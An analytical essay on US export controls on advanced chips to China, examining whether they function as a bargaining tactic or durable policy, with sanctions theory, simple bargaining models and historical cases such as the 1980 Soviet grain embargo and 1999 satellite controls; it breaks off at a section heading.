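# US chip export controls on China: bargaining tactic or durable policy, and the influence of American elections

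## What the controls are and how to tell a tactic from a policy

An export control is a legal rule that requires government permission before certain goods, software or technology can leave a country or change hands abroad. Since 2018 the United States has used such rules to restrict China's access to advanced computer chips and the tools for designing and making them. The restrictions have outlasted two changes of president, but Washington has tightened some, suspended others during trade talks, and licensed certain chips for sale in return for a share of the proceeds. As of December 2026, Nvidia, the leading American designer of AI chips, may apply for permission to sell China its H200, a strong chip of an older generation. The newer Blackwell generation remains off limits, and a rule on the subsidiaries of blacklisted companies is suspended until January 2027.

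People disagree about whether these controls are a bargaining tactic or a durable policy. A government using controls as a tactic imposes, threatens, eases or suspends them to get something from the other side. A government using them as a durable policy keeps them in force whatever the other side offers, usually to deny the other side a capability. The difference matters because a Chinese firm that expects the controls to last has more reason to invest in domestic chips, and an allied government will hesitate to restrict its own exporters for a policy that Washington may trade away. Christopher Padilla, a former Commerce Department official, raised the worry about allies in July 2025, when the United States agreed to let Nvidia resume sales of the H20, a chip weakened for the Chinese market. China had tried for more than 40 years to make security controls negotiable, he wrote, and "They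 have finally succeeded" (Export Compliance Daily, *US to Lift Export Curbs on Nvidia's H20 Chips to China*, 2025).

### Why chips, and why Washington can restrict them

Training and running AI models takes an enormous number of simple calculations, and the chips in AI data centres, chiefly graphics processing units (GPUs), do many of them at once. Only a few companies can make these GPUs, which contain billions of transistors and depend on high-bandwidth memory, a fast and scarce kind of memory, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026). A buyer who cannot get these chips can combine larger numbers of weaker ones, or use remote access, which means renting time on good chips in a data centre abroad.

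No country makes such a chip alone. Nvidia designs its GPUs with specialised software, most of it American. A contract manufacturer, usually TSMC in Taiwan, prints the circuits onto silicon using lithography machines from the Dutch firm ASML and other equipment from American and Japanese suppliers. South Korean firms provide much of the memory. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the United States and a small number of democratic allies as the sole producers of advanced chips and of many of the inputs, which lets them withhold both. Withholding the machines matters as much as withholding the chips. CSIS, a Washington think tank, judged in *Balancing the Ledger* that the Dutch refusal to export ASML's most advanced lithography tools should in principle prevent China from making two- and three-nanometre chips, the most advanced generations.

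The United States has leverage because the most sought-after AI chips are American products and foreign factories use American software and equipment. But that leverage is limited. The Dutch and Japanese governments decide what their own toolmakers may sell, so Washington had to negotiate with both to bring their rules closer to its own, and differences remain (Congressional Research Service, *U.S. Export Controls and China*, 2025).

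### How a control comes into force, and how it goes

The US Constitution gives Congress power over foreign commerce, and Congress has delegated much of that power to the president. For decades it did so through laws with expiry dates, which it often let lapse. Presidents then kept the rules in force by declaring national emergencies, for a total of nearly 24 years before 2018 (Fergusson, Kerr and Casey, 2021, *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act*). The Export Control Reform Act, signed in August 2018, has no expiry date.

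*Title 50* of the U.S. Code sets out the Act's purposes. The government may restrict goods that would contribute significantly to another country's military potential, to the detriment of American security, and goods whose restriction would significantly further foreign policy. It must also weigh the effect on American technological leadership, which, according to the Act, requires American firms to compete in world markets. The list doesn't mention bargaining, although "foreign policy" is broad and could include it.

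The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an office of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces the export rules for commercial goods with military uses. An exporter first checks whether the item is on the BIS control list, and whether the destination, buyer or intended use means the sale needs a licence. If it does, the exporter applies to BIS, which has nine days to decide the application, refer it to other departments or take some other first step. The Departments of State, Defense and Energy then have 30 days to make a recommendation, and BIS treats silence as consent. Departments that disagree can appeal through three interagency bodies and finally to the president, who has no deadline.

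A licence requirement can be strict or lenient, depending on the standard of review. BIS can presume approval, presume denial or decide case by case, and it can open or close a market by changing the standard while leaving the list of restricted goods alone. ABC News reported that BIS changed the standard for the H200 in January 2026. Sellers still need a licence, but BIS now reviews each application case by case, subject to security and supply conditions.

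The Entity List is BIS's list of foreign organisations that cannot receive controlled goods without a licence. A listing does not ban sales outright, though the press often calls the list a blacklist. Between November 2020 and April 2021, BIS approved 113 licences, worth $61.4 billion, for sales to Huawei, a Chinese telecommunications company then on the list, according to the Congressional Research Service (2022). Because officials can allow or block sales to a listed organisation, the licensing record is better evidence of policy than the listing itself.

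The foreign direct product rule extends American authority to goods made abroad. If a Taiwanese factory uses American technology, software or equipment that the rule covers to make a chip for a Chinese customer, the sale can require a licence from BIS. This applies even if the chip has never been in the United States and contains no American parts. In 2020 BIS applied the rule to chips destined for Huawei, which cut the company off from TSMC unless BIS granted a licence.

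The executive can do and undo nearly all of this quickly. In another part of the U.S. Code's *Title 50*, Congress exempted export controls from the usual requirements for public notice and comment and from the ordinary process of court review. The president must notify two congressional committees before amending the regulations but does not need their consent. For example, the Affiliates Rule of September 2025 extended the restrictions on listed companies to any firm that they own by 50% or more. BIS suspended the rule for a year that November. On 5 November 2026, four days before the suspension was to end, it filed the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026), which extended the suspension to 10 January 2027. The document contains no reason for the extension. BIS can tighten controls just as quickly. It filed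 a rule on remote access on 16 November 2026 that took effect on 19 November, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

To keep a control from being traded away in the next negotiation, Congress would have to write it into law, with the president's signature or a two-thirds majority in each chamber to override a veto. The Congressional Research Service lists this as an option for resisting pressure from China and industry to dilute the rules issued since 2022. In April 2024 Congress wrote a foreign direct product rule for Iran into law, but it let the Commerce Secretary waive the requirements in the national interest after a report to four committees, and it ended the authority after seven years. A similar law for China would make a control harder to reverse, but not impossible. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*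 (Faisal, 2026) reported that in early December 2026 congressional leaders were preparing to attach three chip bills to the annual defence bill. *Bessent on AI chip curbs* (Stanciuc, 2026) quoted Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying in November that no new law was needed, only enforcement of the existing rules.

### Three purposes and what each would look like

Officials have given three kinds of reason for imposing or easing controls, one of which is bargaining. In June 2025, after talks in London, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that once China approved export licences for rare earths, metals used in magnets and motors, American measures "will come down as well" (Fortune, 2025). The measures covered chip-design software, jet engines and ethane, a raw material for plastics, according to a later report in Fortune (2025). Withholding ethane does little to hold back a Chinese weapons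 programme, but it hurts Chinese factories, which gives Washington leverage in negotiations.

Another purpose is to deny China a capability. The Biden administration called export controls a "new strategic asset" for keeping "as large a lead as possible" over China (Bloomberg Law, *Trump's U-Turn on Nvidia Spurs Talk of Grand Bargain With China*, 2025). If denial is the aim, officials should refuse to trade the controls away even for a good offer, close loopholes as companies find them, and accept lost sales.

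The remaining purpose is to protect those sales, and with them the place of American technology in the world. Lutnick said in July 2025 that the United States should sell China enough for its developers to "get addicted to the American technology stack", and Bessent warned of a Huawei-built "digital Belt and Road", a reference to China's infrastructure programme abroad; Fortune (2025) reported both remarks. Bessent also said the H20 could go to China if Huawei and others already had an equivalent chip. By this reasoning, the United States would ease controls based on what Chinese companies can already make, without needing a concession from Beijing.

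| Event | If the aim is to bargain | If the aim is to deny | If the aim is to keep sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| China offers a valuable concession | Washington eases the control, and restores it if China reneges | The control stays | The offer changes little |
| A Chinese firm matches the restricted chip | The control loses its value in talks | Washington turns to the equipment and memory behind the Chinese chip | Washington lets the American chip back in |
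| An American firm designs a chip just under the limit | Washington has no strong reason to act | BIS lowers the limit | BIS leaves the limit alone |

Real policies mix these aims. CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls* finds three rationales in the October 2022 rules: cutting China off from advanced AI chips, stopping it from obtaining or making substitutes, and softening the loss to American industry by allowing sales of weaker products. The result is a partial cutoff that combines denial with commerce. The Bureau of Industry and Security still combines the two. Its announcement of the remote access rule, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), pairs national security with a commitment to the global adoption of American technology. In a mixed policy, one aim can still take priority over another, and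 conflicts between them show which one does.

### Why official explanations are poor evidence

How officials describe a control is not a reliable guide to what they intend. An official who plans to trade a control away has good reason to call it non-negotiable first, in order to get more in return. If officials instead drop a control because of industry pressure or a lack of conviction, they may call it a bargaining chip afterwards to make the retreat look like part of a deal.

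In about four months, the government went from justifying the H20 control on security grounds to describing it as negotiable. In April 2025 it told Nvidia that selling the chip to China would require a licence "for the indefinite future", because buyers might use it in a Chinese supercomputer. In June Bessent told a Senate subcommittee that there was "no quid pro quo in terms of chips for rare earths", and cited the H20 control as proof of firmness, as Export Compliance Daily (2025) reported. On 15 July he called the same control "a negotiating chip that we used in Geneva and in London", although the Geneva talks had taken place in May, before his denial to the Senate. By August he was saying that Washington could negotiate over the H20 because it raised no national security issue, according to Export Compliance Daily (2025).

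One reading is that the administration intended to trade the control away from the start, and that its earlier statements were meant to preserve the control's bargaining value. David Sacks, the president's AI adviser, supported this reading when he described the decision as part of the overall trade negotiation. Another reading is that officials imposed the control for security reasons, changed their minds, and then explained the change as bargaining. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had met President Trump days before the announcement. When asked what the exchange had been, Bessent spoke of "a mosaic" and named no particular Chinese concession. Bessent's statements alone cannot establish which reading is correct.

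The text of a rule is weak evidence of whether it is a tactic or a policy. The Act ties the bureau's authority to security and foreign policy, so BIS will justify a rule in those terms whatever its motive. A control that has lasted for years may still be a tactic, because nobody may yet have offered enough to get it lifted. Bargaining can also lead officials to shelve new controls, which a history of published rules would miss. BIS reportedly held back new controls during the tariff talks of 2025, and in November 2026 Trump said that further action on chips could cause a "blow-up with China", as quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump aides Bessent, Lutnick clash over chip exports*.

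### Six questions to put to each case

Conduct is harder to fake than explanation, and six questions bring it out.

1. What was the stated aim? Statements from the day a control began deserve more weight than accounts from the day it ended, and testimony that embarrasses the speaker deserves more than either.
2. Was the control offered or exchanged? Lutnick's remark about rare earth licences was an open offer. Where the only evidence is that a control eased during talks, the case for an exchange is weaker.
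3. What was received? A concession counts if someone can name and date it. In July 2025 BIS dropped its licence requirement for chip-design software after China agreed to resume licensing rare earth magnets, which passes the test.
4. How long did it last? The H20 restriction stood for about three months before Washington promised licences. Duration says most where the other government made a serious offer in the meantime and Washington turned it down.
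5. What election or domestic pressure was near? The United States elects a Congress every two years, so no control is ever more than about a year from a federal election, and closeness by itself proves nothing. A lobbying campaign, a committee's demand or a candidate's promise is better evidence.
6. What did the target do? China can concede, retaliate, stockpile or build its own chips. It can also turn down what Washington releases: after the H20 approval, Chinese authorities raised security concerns about the chip, which is odd treatment for a prize won in negotiation. Its investment in domestic chips needs particular care, because Beijing had adopted the goal of a world-leading industry by 2030 in 2014, four years before the American tightening began.

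## The logic of threatening a cutoff

Suppose a government threatens to cut off chip sales to a rival unless the rival resumes exports of magnets. If the rival agrees, magnet exports resume, chip sales continue, and the government loses almost nothing by having made the threat. If the rival refuses and the government stops the sales, the rival goes without chips and the government's own firms lose revenue. The government also has less left to threaten, and the rival begins looking for other suppliers.

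The political scientist Daniel Drezner (2003), in *The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion*, described a sanctions threat as a short game. The sender makes a demand and threatens to interrupt trade. The target either complies or stands firm, in which case the sender backs down or imposes the sanction. If each side knows what the other would do, and they can divide what is in dispute in any proportion, sanctions should never occur. The target concedes at once if it prefers that to being sanctioned, and the sender makes no threat that it would not carry out.

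In the models Drezner reviewed, governments impose sanctions because one side misjudges how much pain the other will bear, because neither trusts the other to keep a bargain, or because what they are disputing cannot be divided. Mistrust is worst between rivals. A target that expects more disputes fears that conceding now will weaken it in the next one, so threats between Washington and Beijing should succeed less often than threats between friendly governments.

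### The record of threats and sanctions

The economists Hufbauer, Schott and Elliott compiled what was for years the standard list of sanctions, and judged 34% of its 116 cases successful. Only five of the cases ended with a threat alone. If threats tend to work before anyone imposes sanctions, such a list consists mostly of cases where the threat failed. A threat that works quickly leaves few documents, and both governments may prefer to keep it quiet.

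Drezner looked for disputes in which the threats were easier to see. American law sets formal procedures for threatening sanctions over trade barriers, labour standards and environmental rules, and other researchers had already recorded the results. He counted a case as a success when the target made significant concessions and carried them out.

| Subject of dispute | Cases ending at the threat | Success rate | Cases with sanctions imposed | Success rate |
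|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trade barriers | 71 | 56% | 15 | 33% |
| Labour standards | 26 | 58% | 7 | 0% |
| Environmental rules | 38 | 92% | 38 | 53% |
| All | 135 | 67% | 60 | 42% |

The comparison makes threats look more effective than they are, because it counts a threat that failed and led to sanctions as a sanctions case. If all 60 sanctions cases began with a threat, then threats alone won significant concessions in 90 of 195 disputes, or 46%. The lower success rate of imposed sanctions doesn't prove that imposing them was a mistake, because most targets that were willing to concede had already done so. The choice of whom to threaten may also bias the comparison, since governments can avoid making threats they expect to fail.

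A much larger dataset shows a smaller gap. *Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions 1945-2005* (Morgan, Bapat and Kobayashi, 2014) covers 1,412 cases worldwide, of which 567 involved only threats and 845 led to sanctions. Counting negotiated settlements as successes, the paper reports 262 at the threat stage and 314 after imposition. These are 46% of the threat-only cases and 37% of the sanctions cases, if the 388 cases with an unknown or unfinished outcome count as failures. Without the settlements, total successes fall from 576 to 384.

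So threats do somewhat better than sanctions, but neither is reliable. In his lecture slides *What We Know and Don't Know About Economic Sanctions*, Drezner (2026) summed up the record across five datasets as "statistical mediocrity".

These figures apply to chip controls only when Washington uses the controls as a bargaining tactic. Drezner defined economic coercion as a threat or act tied to a stated demand. A control meant to deny China a capability comes with no demand that China could meet, so China's refusal to concede is not evidence of whether the control is working.

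### Why a threat needs a promise

A target that expects punishment whatever it does has no reason to give way. In an interview with Harvard's Belfer Center, the political scientist Reid Pauly used the strategist Thomas Schelling's example of an order to stop or be shot, which is also a promise not to shoot a person who stops. In *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro (2021) argue that coercion succeeds only if the target believes both that defiance will bring punishment and that compliance will bring restraint.

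What a government does to make its threat more believable also makes its promise not to punish compliance less believable. Pauly calls this the assurance dilemma in *When Do Threats Work?*, the introduction to his book *The Art of Coercion* (2025). He writes that a target might expect punishment even after complying because the coercer may have other demands backed by the same sanctions, somebody else may be able to impose the punishment, or a concession may reveal something that invites another threat.

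In the 1970s and 1980s, South Africa faced linked demands over apartheid and its nuclear weapons programme, and its leaders concluded that giving up the weapons would not end the sanctions. The Reagan administration tried to separate the two issues until Congress passed broad sanctions over apartheid. Iraqi officials in the 1990s came to believe that no amount of compliance would lift the sanctions. Saddam Hussein told his advisers that the choice was between sanctions with weapons inspectors and sanctions without them.

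Washington has the same difficulty with chips, since BIS can quickly restore a suspended control and Congress can forbid a sale the president has agreed to. The short suspensions of the Affiliates Rule preserved the threat but gave China little assurance about what would follow. A longer and firmer promise would be worth more to Beijing but harder to reconcile with a policy of denial, because an official who says China must never have a certain chip cannot credibly offer to sell it in exchange for concessions.

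### Control of a hub, and the incentive to escape it

A government can threaten to withhold something only if the target cannot easily get it elsewhere. *Weaponised interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) explains why this kind of dependence is common in a global economy. Firms join the networks that others already use, and the firms at the centre learn more and attract more partners. Over time, trade and information concentrate in a few hubs, many of them in the United States. A government with legal authority over a hub can cut others off from it, which Farrell and Newman call the chokepoint effect.

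A government needs laws and agencies that let it use a hub, as well as the position itself. With its allies, the United States could cut foreign banks out of the main financial messaging system, but it had no comparable legal means of cutting countries off the internet. For chips, it has BIS and the foreign direct product rule. Edward Fishman adds in Foreign Affairs that a chokepoint requires a near monopoly, not just market leadership. He puts Nvidia's share of the AI chip market at more than 85% and China's share of rare earth refining at roughly 90%.

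Such power tends to weaken with use. Farrell and Newman expected that the more a state exploited its hubs, the more others would try to insulate themselves. They studied finance and the internet in detail, but also cited an example involving chips, in which an American ban on the Chinese telecommunications firm ZTE appeared to have made Beijing reconsider its reliance on foreign suppliers.

Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026) model this expectation mathematically in *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation*. Their model has one dominant country, which they call the hegemon, and many others whose firms can buy an input from the hegemon or use a domestic alternative, with events occurring in a fixed order.

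1. Every government sets taxes and subsidies on its own firms' purchases. It cannot change them later.
2. The hegemon makes each foreign firm an offer: pay, in money or in changed behaviour, or lose access to the hegemon's input.
3. The firms accept or refuse, and production follows.

The way to solve the model is to start from the firm's decision and work backwards. Let V be what the firm earns with access, V° what it earns without access, and T the value of what the hegemon demands. The firm accepts if

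V − T ≥ V°

The hegemon therefore raises its demand until T equals V − V°. For example, a hypothetical firm that earns 100 with access and 60 without it will give up as much as 40. That gap is the hegemon's power. After giving up 40, the firm is left with 60, the same amount it would have earned had it refused.

Its government can foresee this when it sets taxes and subsidies. Only a better domestic alternative would help the firm, since it raises the 60. The hegemon would take any gain from cheaper or better imports. The government therefore subsidises the alternative before the hegemon makes any threat. It also has a reason to restrict imports, because the alternative becomes more productive as more firms use it, and imports draw firms away from it.

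In the simplest version of the model, each country's best policy is to stop buying from the hegemon altogether. The hegemon then loses all its power, and every country is worse off than if coercion had been impossible. Clayton and colleagues describe this complete separation as an extreme result. In their general version, governments still reduce their use of the hegemon's inputs, but not necessarily to zero.

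This gives the hegemon a reason to restrain itself. If a firm earns 100 with access and the hegemon commits in advance to taking only 20, the firm keeps 80. Its government then has less reason to push it towards a domestic alternative that would earn it 60, or perhaps 70 after subsidies, and the hegemon collects 20 instead of nothing. The share must be small enough to keep the others buying, and the commitment must be binding, for instance through an international organisation whose rules the hegemon cannot ignore. A verbal promise would not work, because the hegemon would want to take the full 40 once the others depended on it.

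The simple model describes financial services and a hegemon that wants payments. A government that wants to deny chips to a rival cannot use the model's remedy of restraint, because that would mean selling the chips. Another result does apply to denial. A supplier with 95% of a market has much more power than one with 85%, because an extra 10% of supply from elsewhere can give a medium-sized country an alternative. China is a far larger buyer, so a small alternative supply would cover less of its demand.

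### A worked example

A simpler calculation separates the things that might lead a buyer to build its own supply. Let p be the chance of a cutoff, L the buyer's loss in a cutoff if it has no supply of its own, l its loss if it has, and K the cost of building. A buyer that doesn't build expects to lose pL. One that builds expects to lose pl, and pays K whether the cutoff comes or not. Building is worthwhile if

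p(L − l) > K

Suppose, using invented numbers, that L is 100 and l is 40, so the buyer saves 60 in a cutoff if it has its own supply. If building that supply costs 30, the buyer builds it when it thinks the chance of a cutoff is above 0.5.

The cost, K, depends on whether domestic chipmakers have customers, who pay for their factories and find faults in their designs. If imported chips take those customers, K might rise to 45, and the buyer would build only when p is above 0.75. If the state guarantees demand for domestic chips, K might fall to 12, and a p of 0.2 would be enough.

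| Situation | Cost of building (K) | Buyer builds if p is above |
|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 30 | 0.5 |
| Imports take the domestic makers' customers | 45 | 0.75 |
| State guarantees demand | 12 | 0.2 |

*Tradeable Import Certificates for Strategic Supply Security* (2026) models the value of a buyer's concession under threat of a cutoff as half the difference between the two sides' losses in a crisis, measured as political pressure from shortages. If the buyer would lose 100 and the seller 20, the buyer concedes 40. If a domestic supply reduced the buyer's loss to 40, the concession would fall to 10. The buyer can also concede less by finding something to withhold in return. If this raised the seller's loss to 100 as well, the buyer would concede nothing, even with no domestic chips.

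### Does a ban speed up self-sufficiency?

The argument is that a ban can create demand for the domestic industry the seller wanted to hold back. Suppose imports are flowing, so that K, the cost of building that industry, is 45, and the buyer puts the chance of a cutoff at 0.6. Building would save the buyer 36 on average, which is too little to justify the cost. If the seller then imposes a ban, the cutoff is certain and building saves 60. K also falls to 30, because domestic makers no longer compete with foreign ones for customers, so the buyer builds.

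The same reasoning supports a partial cutoff. If the seller withholds its best chips but keeps selling weaker ones, it preserves some of its lead and continues to take customers from the buyer's domestic chipmakers. American officials used this argument to justify selling the H20 and later the H200. The drawback is that the buyer gets real computing power in the meantime, so the policy makes sense only if the delay to domestic production outweighs that gain.

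But p is how likely the buyer thinks a future cutoff is, and a ban is not the only thing that can raise it. A seller that has stopped and restarted sales several times may leave the buyer thinking that another cutoff has a chance of 0.8. That is above 0.75, so the buyer builds even while it can still import. Threats that end in a settlement have a similar effect. In the bargaining example, the buyer conceded 40 without its own supply and 10 with it, a difference of 30. If the buyer expects two such threats, each with the full 100 at stake, its own supply would save it 60, more than the 45 it costs to build. A partial cutoff discourages building only if the buyer trusts the sales to continue, and repeated threats destroy that trust.

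State support also weakens the argument. If the government has lowered K to 12, a buyer that puts the chance of a cutoff at 0.6 will build with or without a ban, so the ban cannot be the reason it builds, and selling it weaker chips will not stop it. The claim that bans speed up self-sufficiency is strongest for a buyer that would otherwise have stayed below the threshold. For a buyer already above it, a ban might still make the effort larger or faster, which a yes-or-no decision cannot capture. Evidence is needed to determine how much Chinese firms changed course after the controls and how much they were already doing under state plans.

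The example also leaves out manufacturing equipment. A ban on chips gives domestic chipmakers more customers, but a ban on chipmaking equipment raises their costs and delays their factories. The United States has restricted both, and the theory doesn't establish which effect is larger.

Supporters of denial can also reply that a substitute may come too late to be worth building. Suppose the 100 is a loss of 20 a year for five years, after which the restricted chips no longer confer much advantage. A loss of 40 then means the buyer needs two years to build its own supply. If it needs four years, it loses 80 before production begins, so building saves only 20. Since building costs 30, it isn't worthwhile even if the cutoff is certain. Denial can therefore succeed when substitutes take longer to build than the advantage lasts. Clayton and colleagues similarly assume that, in the medium run,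 a country cannot build a new financial system after it has lost access to the old one, so it must prepare beforehand. The reply is weaker if the buyer started early or if the advantage lasts long enough for a late substitute to matter.

A ban can speed up self-sufficiency without backfiring, that is, without leaving the target stronger or the sender weaker than if there had been no restriction. In the example, a buyer that responds to a cutoff that is sure to happen by building its own industry spends 30 and still loses 40 while it waits, so over the five years it is 70 worse off than if the chips had kept coming. The ban would leave the buyer stronger only if the new industry later earned back more than 70, through exports or freedom from future threats. The seller could still end up weaker if the sales it gave up had been funding its own next generation of chips.

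## Three earlier cutoffs said to have backfired: Soviet grain, satellites and supercomputer processors

Critics of the chip controls often cite three earlier American cutoffs as warnings. In 1980 the United States stopped most grain sales to the Soviet Union, which then bought from other countries. In 1999 it put commercial satellites under the rules for exporting weapons, and American manufacturers lost customers to European competitors. In 2015 it barred Intel from selling processors to Chinese supercomputer builders, and the next year China unveiled the world's fastest supercomputer, built with Chinese processors.

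People call all three cutoffs failures, but they mean different things by it. If the target finds another supplier, the cutoff is ineffective. That alone is not a backfire, because the target is no stronger than before and may pay more. If the target builds its own supply, it can end up stronger, provided the new industry is worth more than it cost. The sender can also lose its market, even if the target gains nothing, because buyers in other countries start to look for other suppliers.

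### Soviet grain, 1980-81

The Soviet Union began to import large amounts of grain in 1971-72, mostly to feed more livestock so that its people could eat more meat. Over the next eight years it bought an average of 14.5 million tonnes a year, 62% of it American, according to *Lessons To Be Learned From Offsetting The Impact Of The Soviet Grain* (1981), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office. An agreement between the two governments let Moscow buy up to 8 million tonnes a year without asking. In October 1979, during a very poor Soviet harvest, Washington raised the limit to 25 million tonnes for the coming year.

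Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan that December. On 4 January 1980 President Jimmy Carter announced that the United States would not deliver the 17 million tonnes of grain the Soviet Union had ordered beyond the 8 million it had been promised (Carter, in *Address by President Carter to the Nation*). Soybeans and soybean products brought the total withheld to about 18 million tonnes. In a report to Congress, Carter predicted that the Soviet Union would lose up to half of its expected grain imports, run short of feed and have to slaughter animals. The prediction assumed the Soviet Union could not find substitutes elsewhere.

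It found many. GAO recorded that the US Department of Agriculture made a forecast when the embargo began and revised its figures nine months later. The figures below cover July 1979 to June 1980.

| Million tonnes | January 1980 forecast | October 1980 estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet imports expected without an embargo | 34 | 37 |
| American grain cut off | 11 | 12 |
| Replaced from other countries | 2 | 5.7 |
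| Soviet imports with the embargo | 25 | 31 |

The 31 million tonnes were a record. Argentina supplied 2.1 million tonnes more than planned, although it had attended a meeting in Washington where the main exporters informally agreed to cooperate. American officials said private traders had made the sales without encouragement from the Argentine government. Australia, Canada and the European Community shipped another 1.8 million tonnes beyond their plans, which the officials attributed to earlier contracts and the usual tolerances in loading ships. The rest came from smaller sellers such as Thailand and Turkey. In the second year the department expected Soviet imports to reach 34.5 million tonnes, about as much as Soviet ports could unload.

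The effect on Soviet farms was small. Feed use in 1979-80 was about 2% below what the department had expected without an embargo, and higher than the year before. Meat production fell by about 2% in 1980, but the Soviet Union imported a record 700,000 tonnes of meat and kept consumption per person steady.

State Department officials argued that the embargo had done more damage, pointing to higher prices, congested ports and a poorer mix of feed. GAO agreed that Moscow was paying more and that its ports may have been overloaded. The Christian Science Monitor's *The grain embargo did pinch the Russians* argued that the loss was larger than the cancelled contracts, because the harvest was so poor that Soviet buyers would have come back for another 15 to 20 million tonnes. Imports on that scale would probably have exceeded the capacity of Soviet ports, which GAO's sources put at 32 to 36 million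 tonnes a year. The article also noted that average slaughter weights fell by 5% for cattle and 8% for pigs between 1978 and 1980. The embargo may have caused some of this decline, but the comparison starts more than a year before it, and the poor harvest of 1979 would have reduced feed anyway.

The best-known verdict came from the political scientist Robert Paarlberg, whose article "Lessons of the Grain Embargo" appeared in Foreign Affairs in the autumn of 1980. He wrote that when governments set out to teach others a lesson, "The lessons learned are too often one's own". HPPR's *If history proves Russian import ban will fail* quoted that line in 2014, when Russia banned Western food. ChronTime's *The Soviet Grain Embargo*, an unsigned text that appears to condense Paarlberg's article, says an embargo can work only if the government controls its own country's exports, other countries and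 trading companies do not fill the gap, and the lost imports hurt the target.

Carter managed to control American exports, but this was expensive. Farm groups gave him tentative support at first. The government took over the contracts that exporters could no longer fulfill, paying about $2.4 billion for them and reselling them for about $2.1 billion. Including the cost of delaying deliveries, it expected to lose about $475 million. It also bought 8.3 million tonnes of wheat and corn from farmers and grain elevators for $978 million. GAO found that some of the money was spent on low-quality wheat at high prices and on varieties that the embargo had not affected.

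The other two conditions were not met. Moscow offered premium prices, so other exporters redirected grain from their usual customers, and those customers bought American grain instead. Even a complete embargo might not have forced a mass slaughter of livestock at once, because the Soviet Union had grain in reserve. ChronTime adds that bad weather in a later year could have done serious damage if a strict embargo had continued until stocks ran low. But the longer an embargo lasts, the more time new suppliers have to expand, and Argentina had already signed a five-year supply agreement with Moscow.

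#### Who paid for the embargo

American farmers remembered the embargo as the start of their troubles in the 1980s. Reagan, Carter's successor, called it the "first body blow to agriculture" and blamed it for falling prices, billions of dollars in losses and thousands of lost jobs. But *Embargoes, Surplus Disposal, and U.S. Agriculture* (1986), a study by the Department of Agriculture's Economic Research Service, concluded that the 1980 embargo had barely changed the volume of American or world trade, and that government support had more than offset any immediate damage to farmers. It attributed the farm crisis more to recession, high interest rates and the value of the dollar.

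The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. If compensation covered the farmers' immediate losses, taxpayers bore the cost, which Reagan also counted. The department was judging its own programme, but its explanation of trade fits GAO's figures, since Argentina could not sell other buyers the grain it sold to Moscow.

The United States supplied 74% of Soviet grain imports in 1978-79. GAO's figures imply that this share fell to about 45% the next year and about 20% in 1980-81. An embargo lowers that share by design, so whether the United States lost the Soviet market for good depends on what happened after the embargo ended. FERN, a food and farming news organisation, reported a later analysis by four economists which found that American corn and wheat exports never really regained their earlier volumes, and that the American share of the world market declined over the following four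 decades.

The embargo was probably not the only reason. To compensate farmers, the government had raised its support prices for wheat and corn. According to Agri-Pulse's *Trump tariff war fallout recalls Soviet grain embargo aftermath*, those higher prices sheltered foreign producers as they expanded, until Congress cut the support prices substantially in 1985. On that account, the compensation did some of the lasting harm. The four economists, in farmdoc daily (2018), thought it more likely that four embargoes and moratoria in seven years had a greater cumulative effect than any single one.

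There is also some evidence of a turn towards self-sufficiency. Zeimetz, in *Effects on the USSR of the 1980 U.S. Embargo on Agricultural Exports*, concluded that the embargo was one of several reasons Soviet leaders rethought their growing dependence on imported grain, along with poor harvests, a shortage of foreign currency and worsening terms for energy exports. In the short run, however, they imported more grain than ever.

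#### How an election ended it

By law the embargo would have expired after a year, but Carter's administration renewed it in January 1981, after he had lost the election. The American Farm Bureau, a large farmers' organisation, had already withdrawn its support in April 1980, and members of both houses of Congress had introduced bills to end the embargo.

Reagan had campaigned against the grain embargo. On 24 April 1981, three months after taking office, he lifted it "as I promised to do", saying that the policy was ineffective and had unfairly singled out farmers (Reagan (1981)). Time's *Bowing to domestic pressure, Reagan ends the grain embargo* noted that it had been unpopular with Midwestern voters. Three weeks after the decision, Gutman's *Reagan's grain decision still mystifies* reported that Reagan had acted against the advice of his secretary of state, Alexander Haig, and that the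 head of NATO had publicly complained that the decision had weakened the American position. There was still no sign of the large early sales that farmers had hoped for.

Washington lifted the grain embargo while Soviet troops were still in Afghanistan, where they stayed until 1989. The evidence for an electoral cause is unusually direct, because Reagan promised as a candidate to end the embargo and, as president, cited both that promise and the farmers it was meant to help. The embargo was never much of a bargaining tactic, since Carter had presented it as punishment for aggression and Reagan dropped it to satisfy Americans, not to settle anything with Moscow.

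### Commercial satellites, 1999-2014

The satellite rules began with an accident in 1996, the year the Clinton administration moved commercial communications satellites from the State Department's munitions list to the Commerce Department's list of civilian goods with military uses. That February, a Chinese rocket carrying an American-built satellite crashed. Engineers from the American companies Loral and Hughes joined Chinese engineers in a review and identified possible causes. The Defense Department later concluded that the review had probably helped China find the fault, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *U.S. Space Industry "Deep Dive" Assessment* (2014). This worried US officials because satellite rockets have much in common with long-range missiles.

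The Cox Report, produced by a House committee, concluded that both companies had committed a serious violation by providing a defence service without a licence. In October 1998, before the committee had finished its investigation and a few weeks before the midterm elections, Congress used Section 1513 of the annual defence authorisation act to return satellites and related equipment to the munitions list, effective in 1999. Because Congress made the change by statute, no president could reverse it by regulation. The chip bills of December 2026 would also set controls by statute.

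The State Department's International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR) treated a commercial satellite much like a weapon, and they applied to sales to France as well as China. If a European manufacturer used a controlled American part, it needed American permission to export the finished satellite, and it could not expect permission for a launch in China. One cheap part could therefore restrict a satellite worth hundreds of millions of dollars. Manufacturers could avoid this most easily by leaving the American part out.

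#### What American companies lost

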